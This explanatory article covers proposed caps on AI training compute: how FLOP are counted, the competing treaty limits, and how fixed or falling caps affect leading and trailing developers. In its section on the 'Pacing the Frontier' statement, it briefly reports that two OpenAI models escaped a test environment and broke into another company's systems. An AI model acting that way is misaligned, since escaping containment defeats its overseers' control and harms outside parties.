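# Staged, tiered and ratcheting compute caps: how limits on AI training treat leaders and followers

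## What a compute cap limits

A compute cap is a rule against training an AI system with more than a stated amount of computation. It is a form of compute governance, the attempt to control AI through the hardware it needs. No government has adopted a compute cap. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several since 2023, mostly as the core of an international treaty, and the limits they propose differ by a factor of a thousand or more. The limit and how it changes over time determine how much a cap constrains the leading AI companies and those behind them.

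### Counting operations

In training, a developer's computers adjust the billions of numbers that make up a model until the model predicts its data well. "Compute" can mean the hardware that does this work or the amount of work done. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where each step in the exponent means ten times as many operations.

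Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that does useful work 40% of the time completes about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in three months.

A cap on training compute is also a rough limit on capability, because models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Pistillo and colleagues also argue for regulating compute because nobody can train a large model without it, the total is an objective number, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. A developer can also estimate the total before the run starts, which is especially important for a cap because a ban that applies only once the model exists comes too late. And because a run near the top of the range costs millions of dollars, a high limit does not affect universities and small firms.

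Large training runs are also hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train and consumed 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The chips come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI treaties, notes that one company makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, three make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips.

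Below that size, the visible evidence of a data centre declines quickly. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that on the roof of a hospital or supermarket. At the rate assumed above, its chips would complete 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The argument from visible hardware therefore supports a high cap much better than a low one.

### Where the count misleads

FLOP measure the computation used to train a model. With better training methods and data, the same number of operations can produce a more capable model. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) accept that such improvements would soon make any fixed limit out of date.

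How a developer spends its compute also matters. Developers first train a model in a long general run, called pre-training, and then refine it on narrower tasks and feedback in post-training. OpenAI's GPT-5 is more capable than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but took less training compute, so ranking the two by FLOP gives the wrong order. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to return to larger runs once it has learned to scale up post-training productively, so the reversal may be temporary.

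Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean only the final run that produces a model. This leaves out the experiments a developer does to work out how to carry out that run. If they were included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A cap on only the final run would not limit any of this experimental work.

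A developer can also use compute after training, by letting a finished model reason for longer over each question. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that researchers disagree about whether a limit should count post-training and use as well as pre-training. If a cap leaves out these later stages, developers have a reason to shift their effort to them. Including them requires tracking a model throughout its life, which loses some of the simplicity that made FLOP an attractive measure.

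The alternatives to compute are harder to police. Scholefield and colleagues note that the quality of training data has no standard measure, model architecture is hard to quantify, and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) mostly tracks compute but is harder to monitor. Direct tests of dangerous capabilities need a model to test, and Al Ramiah and colleagues object that such tests cannot detect a failure that nobody has thought of. Compute is a poor proxy, but a regulator can check it in advance.

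### Caps and thresholds

The laws written so far impose duties on developers who train above a compute threshold, but don't forbid the training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and its developer must then evaluate the model, report incidents to the regulator and take other precautions. The EU can revise the threshold. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California bill with the same initial threshold, which also would not have banned training, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

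Because of this difference, a cap can tolerate less error in the measure than a threshold for duties can. If a harmless model crosses a threshold for duties, its developer loses some time and money on tests, but a harmless model that would cross a cap never gets built. Pistillo and colleagues defend compute thresholds as a filter that prompts further scrutiny, and warn against treating the number as an end in itself. Their argument for FLOP therefore supports a cap only if one also believes that a dangerous model might slip through the scrutiny and that the damage would be too great to risk. Most people who propose caps do believe this.

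A single treaty can contain both kinds of limit. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft by Tolga Bilge that would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP and would bar everyone, including that laboratory, from developing models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### The proposed numbers

Koopmanschap and Barten found four detailed proposals that would prohibit training above a specified level of compute. The strictest is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by Scher and colleagues (2025), followed by the proposal from Al Ramiah and colleagues. The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column below compares each limit with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run publicly known in September 2026.

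| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | Computing speed forbidden above | Prohibition relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 1/500 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | 1/50 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 2 times |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 2 times |

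The second row needs a caveat because Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, but crossing it triggers closer scrutiny, which sounds more like a threshold than a cap. However, Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, and the later one lists the figure as a prohibition.

The two caps of 10^27 FLOP also differ in practice because they come with different speed limits. A cluster running nonstop at Aguirre's maximum speed reaches 10^27 FLOP in just under four months, so his speed limit and his cap on total compute restrict runs of ordinary length to about the same size. At the maximum speed in *A Narrow Path*, the same total takes more than three years. Three months of training at that speed yield about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the effective cap for a run of ordinary length.

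In 2023, Miotti and Wasil proposed a treaty whose main provision was a global compute cap of 10^21 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti later co-wrote, sets its prohibition at 10^27 FLOP, a million times higher.

Companies have already completed training runs far above two of the four caps. The other two were apparently meant to stop the next generation of runs, but runs above those caps may also have happened already. Epoch AI finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. If the largest runs kept to that pace after Grok 4, they would have reached between 3 × 10^27 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the autumn of 2026, above every prohibition in the table. No published estimate confirms a run of that size. The leading companies may have slowed the growth of their final runs and put the compute elsewhere,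 as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or they may no longer disclose enough for outsiders to tell.

All these estimates are shaky, because many developers do not publish their training compute, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, says it can be hard to work out. Where a company reveals too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI has inferred training compute from a language model's benchmark scores. That method relies on the link between compute and capability, which better algorithms weaken. It would make a small company with unusually efficient methods look like one with an unusually large cluster, which is a problem for anyone trying to measure how far smaller developers lag behind. An inspector with access to a developer's records would avoid this problem, but would still have to decide which operations count.

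### Leaders and followers

A few terms recur in every discussion of how a cap affects competing developers.

- The frontier is the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, and the compute used to train them. The two can belong to different companies: Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, set a new record on Epoch's index of capabilities in November 2026, while the largest known training run was xAI's.
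- A leader trains at the frontier. A follower trains with less compute or reaches the same capability later. If one company trains at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and another at 10^25, the second is a follower, and so is a third that matches the leader's model a year afterwards.
- Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute buys. If it improves threefold a year, a model that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP today takes 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after.
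- Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. With training compute C and a yearly gain of g, it equals C × g^t after t years. At a threefold gain, a run of 10^25 FLOP two years after the reference date has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25.
- Grandfathering means letting models trained before a cap took effect stay in use although they exceed it. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP with grandfathering, xAI could go on selling Grok 4, at fifty times the limit, and no newcomer could build its equal.

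A single yearly rate for algorithmic efficiency is a simplification. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP might improve it by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If real innovations behave this way, developers under a low cap would gain less from new algorithms than the measured progress of today's leaders suggests.

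### Pacing the frontier

For several years caps were mainly a subject for researchers and campaigners. That changed on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warn that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control, and that no company or country is in a position to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One copy of the statement carries 1,171 names, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the count had passed 1,200 by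 the next day.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes OpenAI and Anthropic welcoming the idea of pacing. The statement's signatories ask for the ability to slow down rather than a slowdown, and the statement does not mention compute. They disagree about the means. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic.

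Concrete schemes followed within days. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a share cap, which limits the fraction of a developer's compute that may go to making AI more capable. This limit covers experiments, which a cap on the final training run misses. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% share cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year, but they expect that a year would not be enough on its own.

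A compute cap applies to unequal competitors, so the choice between caps depends partly on what happens to the gap between leaders and followers. A cap can stay fixed, fall as algorithms improve, rise in stages, keep a set distance from the frontier, or set different limits for leaders and followers, and each design affects the gap differently. The effect also depends on whether the gap is measured in compute or capability. Compute convergence means that followers come to train with as much compute as leaders, though they may still build weaker systems because they know less about how to use it. Capability convergence means that followers' systems become as capable as the leaders', whatever compute they use.

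It is also unclear whether a small gap between leaders and followers is good or bad. If many developers have nearly equal systems, dangerous technology may have spread to more people than anyone can watch, but it may also be that no single company or country is far enough ahead to impose its will on the rest.

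## Why developers gather just below a fixed cap

A developer under a compute cap has reason to use almost all the compute the cap allows, because models trained with more compute tend to perform better. It would stop slightly short of the limit in case an inspector counts the operations differently. Developers that cannot yet afford a run that large keep growing until they can. A fixed cap therefore stops the leaders from increasing their training compute while the followers catch up. Algorithms can still improve, so by the time the followers' models become as capable as the leaders', all of them are more capable than any model was when the cap began.

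### Three developers under one cap

Suppose a leader has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, a medium-sized follower, M, has used 10^26, and a small follower, S, has used 10^25. A cap then takes effect at 10^27 FLOP, the figure in both *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal. Each follower increases its training compute fivefold a year, the pace Epoch AI found for frontier models, and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year for everyone.

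A follower that starts at C FLOP reaches the cap after ln(10^27 / C) / ln 5 years. That is 1.4 years for M (ln 10 / ln 5) and 2.9 years for S (ln 100 / ln 5).

| Years after the cap | Leader's training compute | M's | S's | Leader's effective compute | M's | S's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
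| 2 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2.7 × 10^28 |

After three years, all three developers train at 10^27 FLOP, and each run has 27 times the effective compute of the leader's first run. From then on, effective compute triples each year for all three.

The followers pass the leader's starting level of effective compute well before they reach the cap. M's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year (5 × 3), so M matches the leader's first model after ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, using only about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. S does the same after 1.7 years. If a government set the cap at 10^27 FLOP because the leader's first model seemed about as capable as it was willing to allow, within a year that much compute would be enough to train a more capable model.

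The cap still slows the leader a great deal. Under the cap, the leader takes three years to increase its effective compute by a factor of 27. If its training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have done so in under 15 months, and after three years it would have had 125 times the effective compute the cap allows. But M would still have been ten times behind the leader and S a hundred times behind, whereas under the cap both gaps disappear.

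If algorithms stood still, the three would converge on the leader's starting level instead. MIRI's draft agreement, with its cap of 10^24 FLOP, tries to hold algorithms still by restricting research into better ones and having inspectors check that monitored runs use only methods from before the agreement. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that the limit would be a gamble even if algorithms stood still, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligent system. MIRI also expects the agreement to take a year or two to come into force, and until then better algorithms would keep increasing the capability achievable with 10^24 FLOP.

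### How fast algorithms improve

A threefold yearly gain is near the bottom of the published range of roughly 3-fold to 60-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three similar estimates. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about fourfold, and a study of open-model prices found about threefold.

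Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates the effect of compute from that of algorithms by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. It counts any improvement that the extra compute cannot explain as algorithmic progress. Estimates for three model families ranged from no gain to 50-fold a year. For frontier models, the central estimate is ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

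MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figure. It measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that an earlier model has already reached. Using models from 2023 to 2025, the author drew a line for each capability level through the models that reached it with the least training compute. The weighted average of the slopes is about 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

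The scenario is very sensitive to this number. The next table shows how the results change when only the gain in efficiency varies and the followers' compute still grows fivefold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | M matches the leader's first model after | S matches it after | Value of a run at the cap after three years, in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10 months | 20 months | 27 times the first |
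| 9-fold | 7 months | 15 months | 729 times |
| 20-fold | 6 months | 12 months | 8,000 times |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 10 months | 216,000 times |

The dates in the middle columns vary by months, but the last column varies by a factor of 8,000. A regulator who doesn't know the rate can therefore predict fairly well when followers will reach today's frontier, but can hardly predict how capable everyone's models will be after three years at the cap.

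The bottom rows are probably too high for a world with a cap. MIRI's figures come from years when the leaders kept training larger models that followers could learn from. Newer models also tend to reason longer before answering, so part of the measured saving in training compute is offset by the extra compute needed to run them. Developers may also have tuned their newer models to the benchmarks. On the other hand, threefold may be too low, because it is based mostly on older data and on pre-training alone. After surveying the evidence, Epoch AI estimates a gain of several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

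Developers also probably don't all gain at the same rate. Epoch AI suspects that most of the improvement comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. A follower can read about a new algorithm in a paper, but it may have to buy or make the data.

Scale also matters, as Davidson argued. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a total gain of only 7.9-fold in small models compared with the LSTM, an older kind of network. Including gains that grow with the size of the run raises its estimate for the same period to about 3,360-fold. Most of the progress came from one change, replacing the LSTM with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If later innovations follow this pattern, S gains less than the leader while its runs are small and makes up the difference as it nears the cap. The gains would also arrive in occasional jumps, so a cap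 might look stable for a few years and then suddenly allow much more capable models.

Developers' training compute can also converge without their models becoming equally capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. A developer at the cap with year-old methods has a third of the leader's effective compute if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, but only a sixtieth if it improves 60-fold. Faster algorithmic progress therefore makes the leaders' methods more valuable, provided they can keep them secret.

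### Whether followers can pay for the growth

The scenario's most generous assumption about the followers is that their compute grows fivefold a year. That is the growth rate for frontier developers, who have had most of the money. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has improved only 1.49-fold a year since 2023, so a developer must spend about 3.4 times as much each year to get five times the compute. Even the leaders may not manage this for long. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that continuing to scale at this pace would take dramatic economic changes. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their longest economical length, about nine months, around 2027.

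However, a follower under a fixed cap has an easier task than a leader without one, because its target does not move and chips get cheaper in the meantime. S needs a hundred times more compute after 2.9 years, but that compute costs only about 32 times more. At the price implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the cost of its training run would rise from about $10 million to about $300 million, which many large companies and most governments could afford.

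Slower growth delays convergence but doesn't prevent it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the growth in spending on large training runs at 2.4-fold a year. Because chips are also getting cheaper, compute grows about 3.6-fold a year at that rate of spending, and S reaches the cap after 3.6 years instead of 2.9. If S never raised its budget, it would need more than eleven years to train at 10^27 FLOP, but better algorithms and cheaper chips together would let it match the leader's first model in about three years.

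Some developers behind the leader have raised their spending quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. It is less clear whether smaller followers can save money on experiments by learning from the leaders. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their costs when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI found that MiniMax devotes a relatively high share of its research compute to final training runs, as expected of a company that is catching up, but Z.ai does not.

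### How many models would reach a fixed limit

Three developers are enough to show the mechanism, but a regulator would have to deal with many more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many publicly released models will exceed various amounts of training compute by the end of 2028, assuming no cap. Kumar and Manning fitted their forecasting model to 296 systems from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database.

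Kumar and Manning first project the total compute the world will use for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. That rate averages a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold and the historical rate of 6.3-fold, using weights they admit are subjective. They then assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divide this training compute among runs of different sizes following the historical pattern, in which runs within a factor of ten of the largest take about 90% of it. They run the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities, including the share of compute that goes to the largest run.

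The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows count all models released by the end of the year, and the last row counts only that year's new models.

| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
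| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The fixed thresholds and the last row differ partly because the former are running totals and the latter is a yearly count. But the yearly number of new models above 10^25 FLOP also rises, from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, while the number near the largest run stays at about 15. A threshold tied to the frontier would therefore give a regulator a steadier workload.

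Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% intervals. They had fitted the model to data that included those years, so this is weaker support than a test on unseen data would give. The database leaves out many less prominent models, so the forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high, especially far below the frontier.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and gives similar numbers. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 total would be about 60 if investment stalls, and more than 500 if investment booms and spreads to more developers.

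The actual count dates from June 2025, when Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that it thought were smaller but could not rule out. Kumar and Manning's median forecast rises from 23 at the start of 2025 to 45 at the end, so 33 at midyear is almost exactly on course. The match is partly luck, because eight of the 33 models had no numerical estimate, and estimates from benchmark scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the following months, and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it.

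These totals count models, and the 33 on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers. Kumar and Manning expect 27 models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028. Under a cap at that level, those models would presumably end up just below it. If each developer still accounted for two or three of them, perhaps ten developers, rather than hundreds, would be training just below the cap within two or three years. This estimate is very rough, and a cap might also discourage some of the investment behind the forecast.

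### The same cap with unequal numbers of chips

Suppose the leader and S both train models with 10^27 FLOP and equally good algorithms, but the leader has ten times as many chips for running its models. Given the same time to think, a single copy of the leader's model is no better than a single copy of S's. But the leader can run ten times as many copies, or let each copy reason ten times as long about a problem.

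The extra running time can substitute for training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons at length or tries many times. It also lists, citing Pistillo and Villalobos, other ways to get frontier capabilities from a run below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an already trained model.

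So whether the two developers have converged in capability depends on the task. If one copy on modest hardware can help a criminal break into a computer network, S is as dangerous as the leader. If the task is to automate AI research, where thousands of copies can work in parallel, the leader is still well ahead. A government that mainly fears misuse should treat the two as having converged, but one that fears one company pulling away from the rest should not.

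The leading companies already differ in this way, though by less than a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) was using about 615,000. SpaceXAI had the fewest of the five companies compared, although it had carried out the largest known training run.

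A fixed cap could widen such differences. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. If its chips did useful work 40% of the time, the research half of its December fleet could complete 10^27 FLOP in about a month. A developer of that size training one model a year at the cap could use those chips for the other eleven months to run experiments or more copies of the finished model. S would have much less compute left over. It could rent more chips, as Anthropic and Google now do from SpaceX, and a cap that counts only training would not limit how many it rented.

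## Caps that fall as algorithms improve

A regulator can offset better algorithms by lowering the cap as they arrive. If efficiency triples in a year and the cap drops to a third, the best model anyone may train stays about as capable as before. Followers still catch up with the leaders, and sooner than under a fixed cap.

### Where the idea came from

In TIME in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and a ceiling on training compute that governments would lower over the following years as algorithms became more efficient. He did not say where the ceiling should start or how fast it should fall. He allowed no exceptions for governments or armed forces, and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. An open letter had just asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful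 than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little.

In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a single international facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They suggested banning everyone else from training above 10^24 FLOP. They expected compute to remain a workable measure only until algorithms improved significantly, so they advised lowering the threshold over time, but they gave no schedule. They recognised that the facility's own research could add to the problem, because its scientists would look for ways to get the same capability from smaller, safer models, and anyone who learned those methods could apply them to the largest existing models. They therefore wanted the facility to vet its research before sharing it, even with member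 states.

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, set the same cap as the MAGIC proposal, 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency had tripled every year since the MAGIC proposal, a cap lowered to match would have been about 10^23 FLOP by then.

### The numbers in MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft sets no timetable for lowering the cap, though the treaty's governing bodies could change every threshold.

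The ban on training above 10^24 FLOP is a precaution. MIRI compares not knowing how much compute is dangerous to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. The limit is a little below the compute used to train strong open models of mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense, so setting the limit below them leaves some room for algorithms to improve. A run at the limit would cost about $1 million. MIRI accepts that too low a limit would sacrifice a great deal of value, but considers too high a limit much worse.

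Monitoring would begin at 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips take about a week to do that much training, so a hobbyist is unlikely to reach this threshold by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. By watching these medium-sized runs, the inspectors would also learn whether algorithms were still improving and whether the thresholds therefore needed to come down.

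A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, mainly because the draft grandfathers existing models. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had published weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Governments cannot stop people from using a model they have already downloaded, but they can try to stop anyone from retraining it on a large scale. The draft counts all further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training, so a developer could not avoid the limit by calling it a continuation of the original run.

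Finally, owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility. A cluster of 16 could stay unmonitored, but it would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP if it used 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed, and its chips did useful work half the time.

### The rule and what it holds level

If a cap starts at C0 FLOP and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the regulator can hold the effective compute of the largest permitted run constant with this rule:

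cap(t) = C0 / g^t

After t years, a run at the cap has an effective compute of (C0 / g^t) × g^t = C0. This example uses the same three developers as the fixed-cap example (the leader, M and S), with C0 = 10^27 FLOP and g = 3. The followers' compute again grows fivefold a year until they reach the cap.

| Years after the cap | Cap and leader's training compute | M's | S's | Leader's effective compute | M's | S's |
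|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 |

A run at the falling cap always has the same effective compute as the leader's first model, so each follower reaches the cap when it matches that model. This takes M 0.85 years and S 1.7 years, compared with 1.4 and 2.9 years to reach the fixed cap, because the cap falls while their own compute grows. M reaches it at about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP and then has to shrink its runs every year, as the leader does.

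S would get there in about three years even if it never raised its budget. At the price implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a run at the cap costs about $1 billion at the start and about $11 million three years later, when the permitted run is smaller. Far more developers could afford the later run. So a falling cap limits how capable the group becomes without limiting how close its members are, and it probably lets more developers join.

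The formula assumes that everyone's algorithms improve at the same rate. If S's methods improved only twofold a year while the cap fell threefold, S would lose a third of its effective compute each year once it was at the cap. A regulator who based g on the leaders' private methods could therefore keep followers behind without meaning to.

Davidson argued that many innovations help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a falling cap pushes developers towards run sizes at which recent algorithms help them less, and a regulator who measured g on the largest models would lower the cap further than necessary.

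### The cost of misjudging the rate

Suppose the regulator lowers the cap by a factor of h a year, but efficiency improves by a factor of g. After t years, the effective compute of the best permitted run is C0 × (g / h)^t, where C0 is the starting cap, so even a moderate gap between g and h compounds quickly. The next table shows the results after three years for a cap that starts at 10^27 FLOP and falls threefold a year. The last two columns give the cap that would have kept effective compute constant, and how long 16 H100s would take to reach that cap under MIRI's assumptions.

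| True yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in permitted effective compute | Cap needed to prevent any growth | Time for 16 H100s to reach that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | none | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 74 years |
| 6-fold | 8 times | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 years |
| 16-fold | about 150 times | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 8,000 times | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 days |

The last two rates come from MIRI's study of catch-up progress and are probably too high for a world with a cap. But a sixfold gain is well within the published range, and it would raise permitted models' effective compute as much in three years as doubling every year would.

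A regulator could test new models each year and correct the cap, rather than commit to one rate for three years. If the true gain were 16-fold a year, the threefold schedule would let effective compute grow about fivefold before the first correction, compared with 150-fold over three years. Any models trained during that first year would still exist.

Yearly reviews would also miss sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. After a jump of that size, developers could train models with about seven times as much effective compute within the existing cap before anyone had agreed on a lower one.

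### Smaller runs are harder to find

A lower cap is harder to enforce because a forbidden run needs fewer chips. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, a three-month run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 130,000 H100s. If the cap starts there and falls threefold each year, a run at the cap takes about 4,800 H100s after three years and about 130 after a little over six, when the cap reaches 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could find a data centre with 1,000 H100s, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Newer chips are faster, so a run would need even fewer of them.

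The draft agreement tries to address this by tracking chips as well as training runs. If inspectors know where nearly all AI chips are and what they are running, a developer cannot hide a small run in a declared facility. A developer could still hide one in an undeclared cluster or in a permitted cluster of up to 16 H100s. MIRI argues that a two-year run on 16 chips would be longer than any before it and that someone might notice it, but concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of that size reliably.

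The 730-day figure also assumes that the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP. If MIRI's cap had to fall threefold a year, it would be 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years, and the same 16 chips would reach it in 81 days. After about three years, it would be low enough for a single H100 to reach in a year. A cap that starts at 10^27 FLOP would take more than nine years to fall to that level at the same rate, but less than four if it fell sixteenfold a year.

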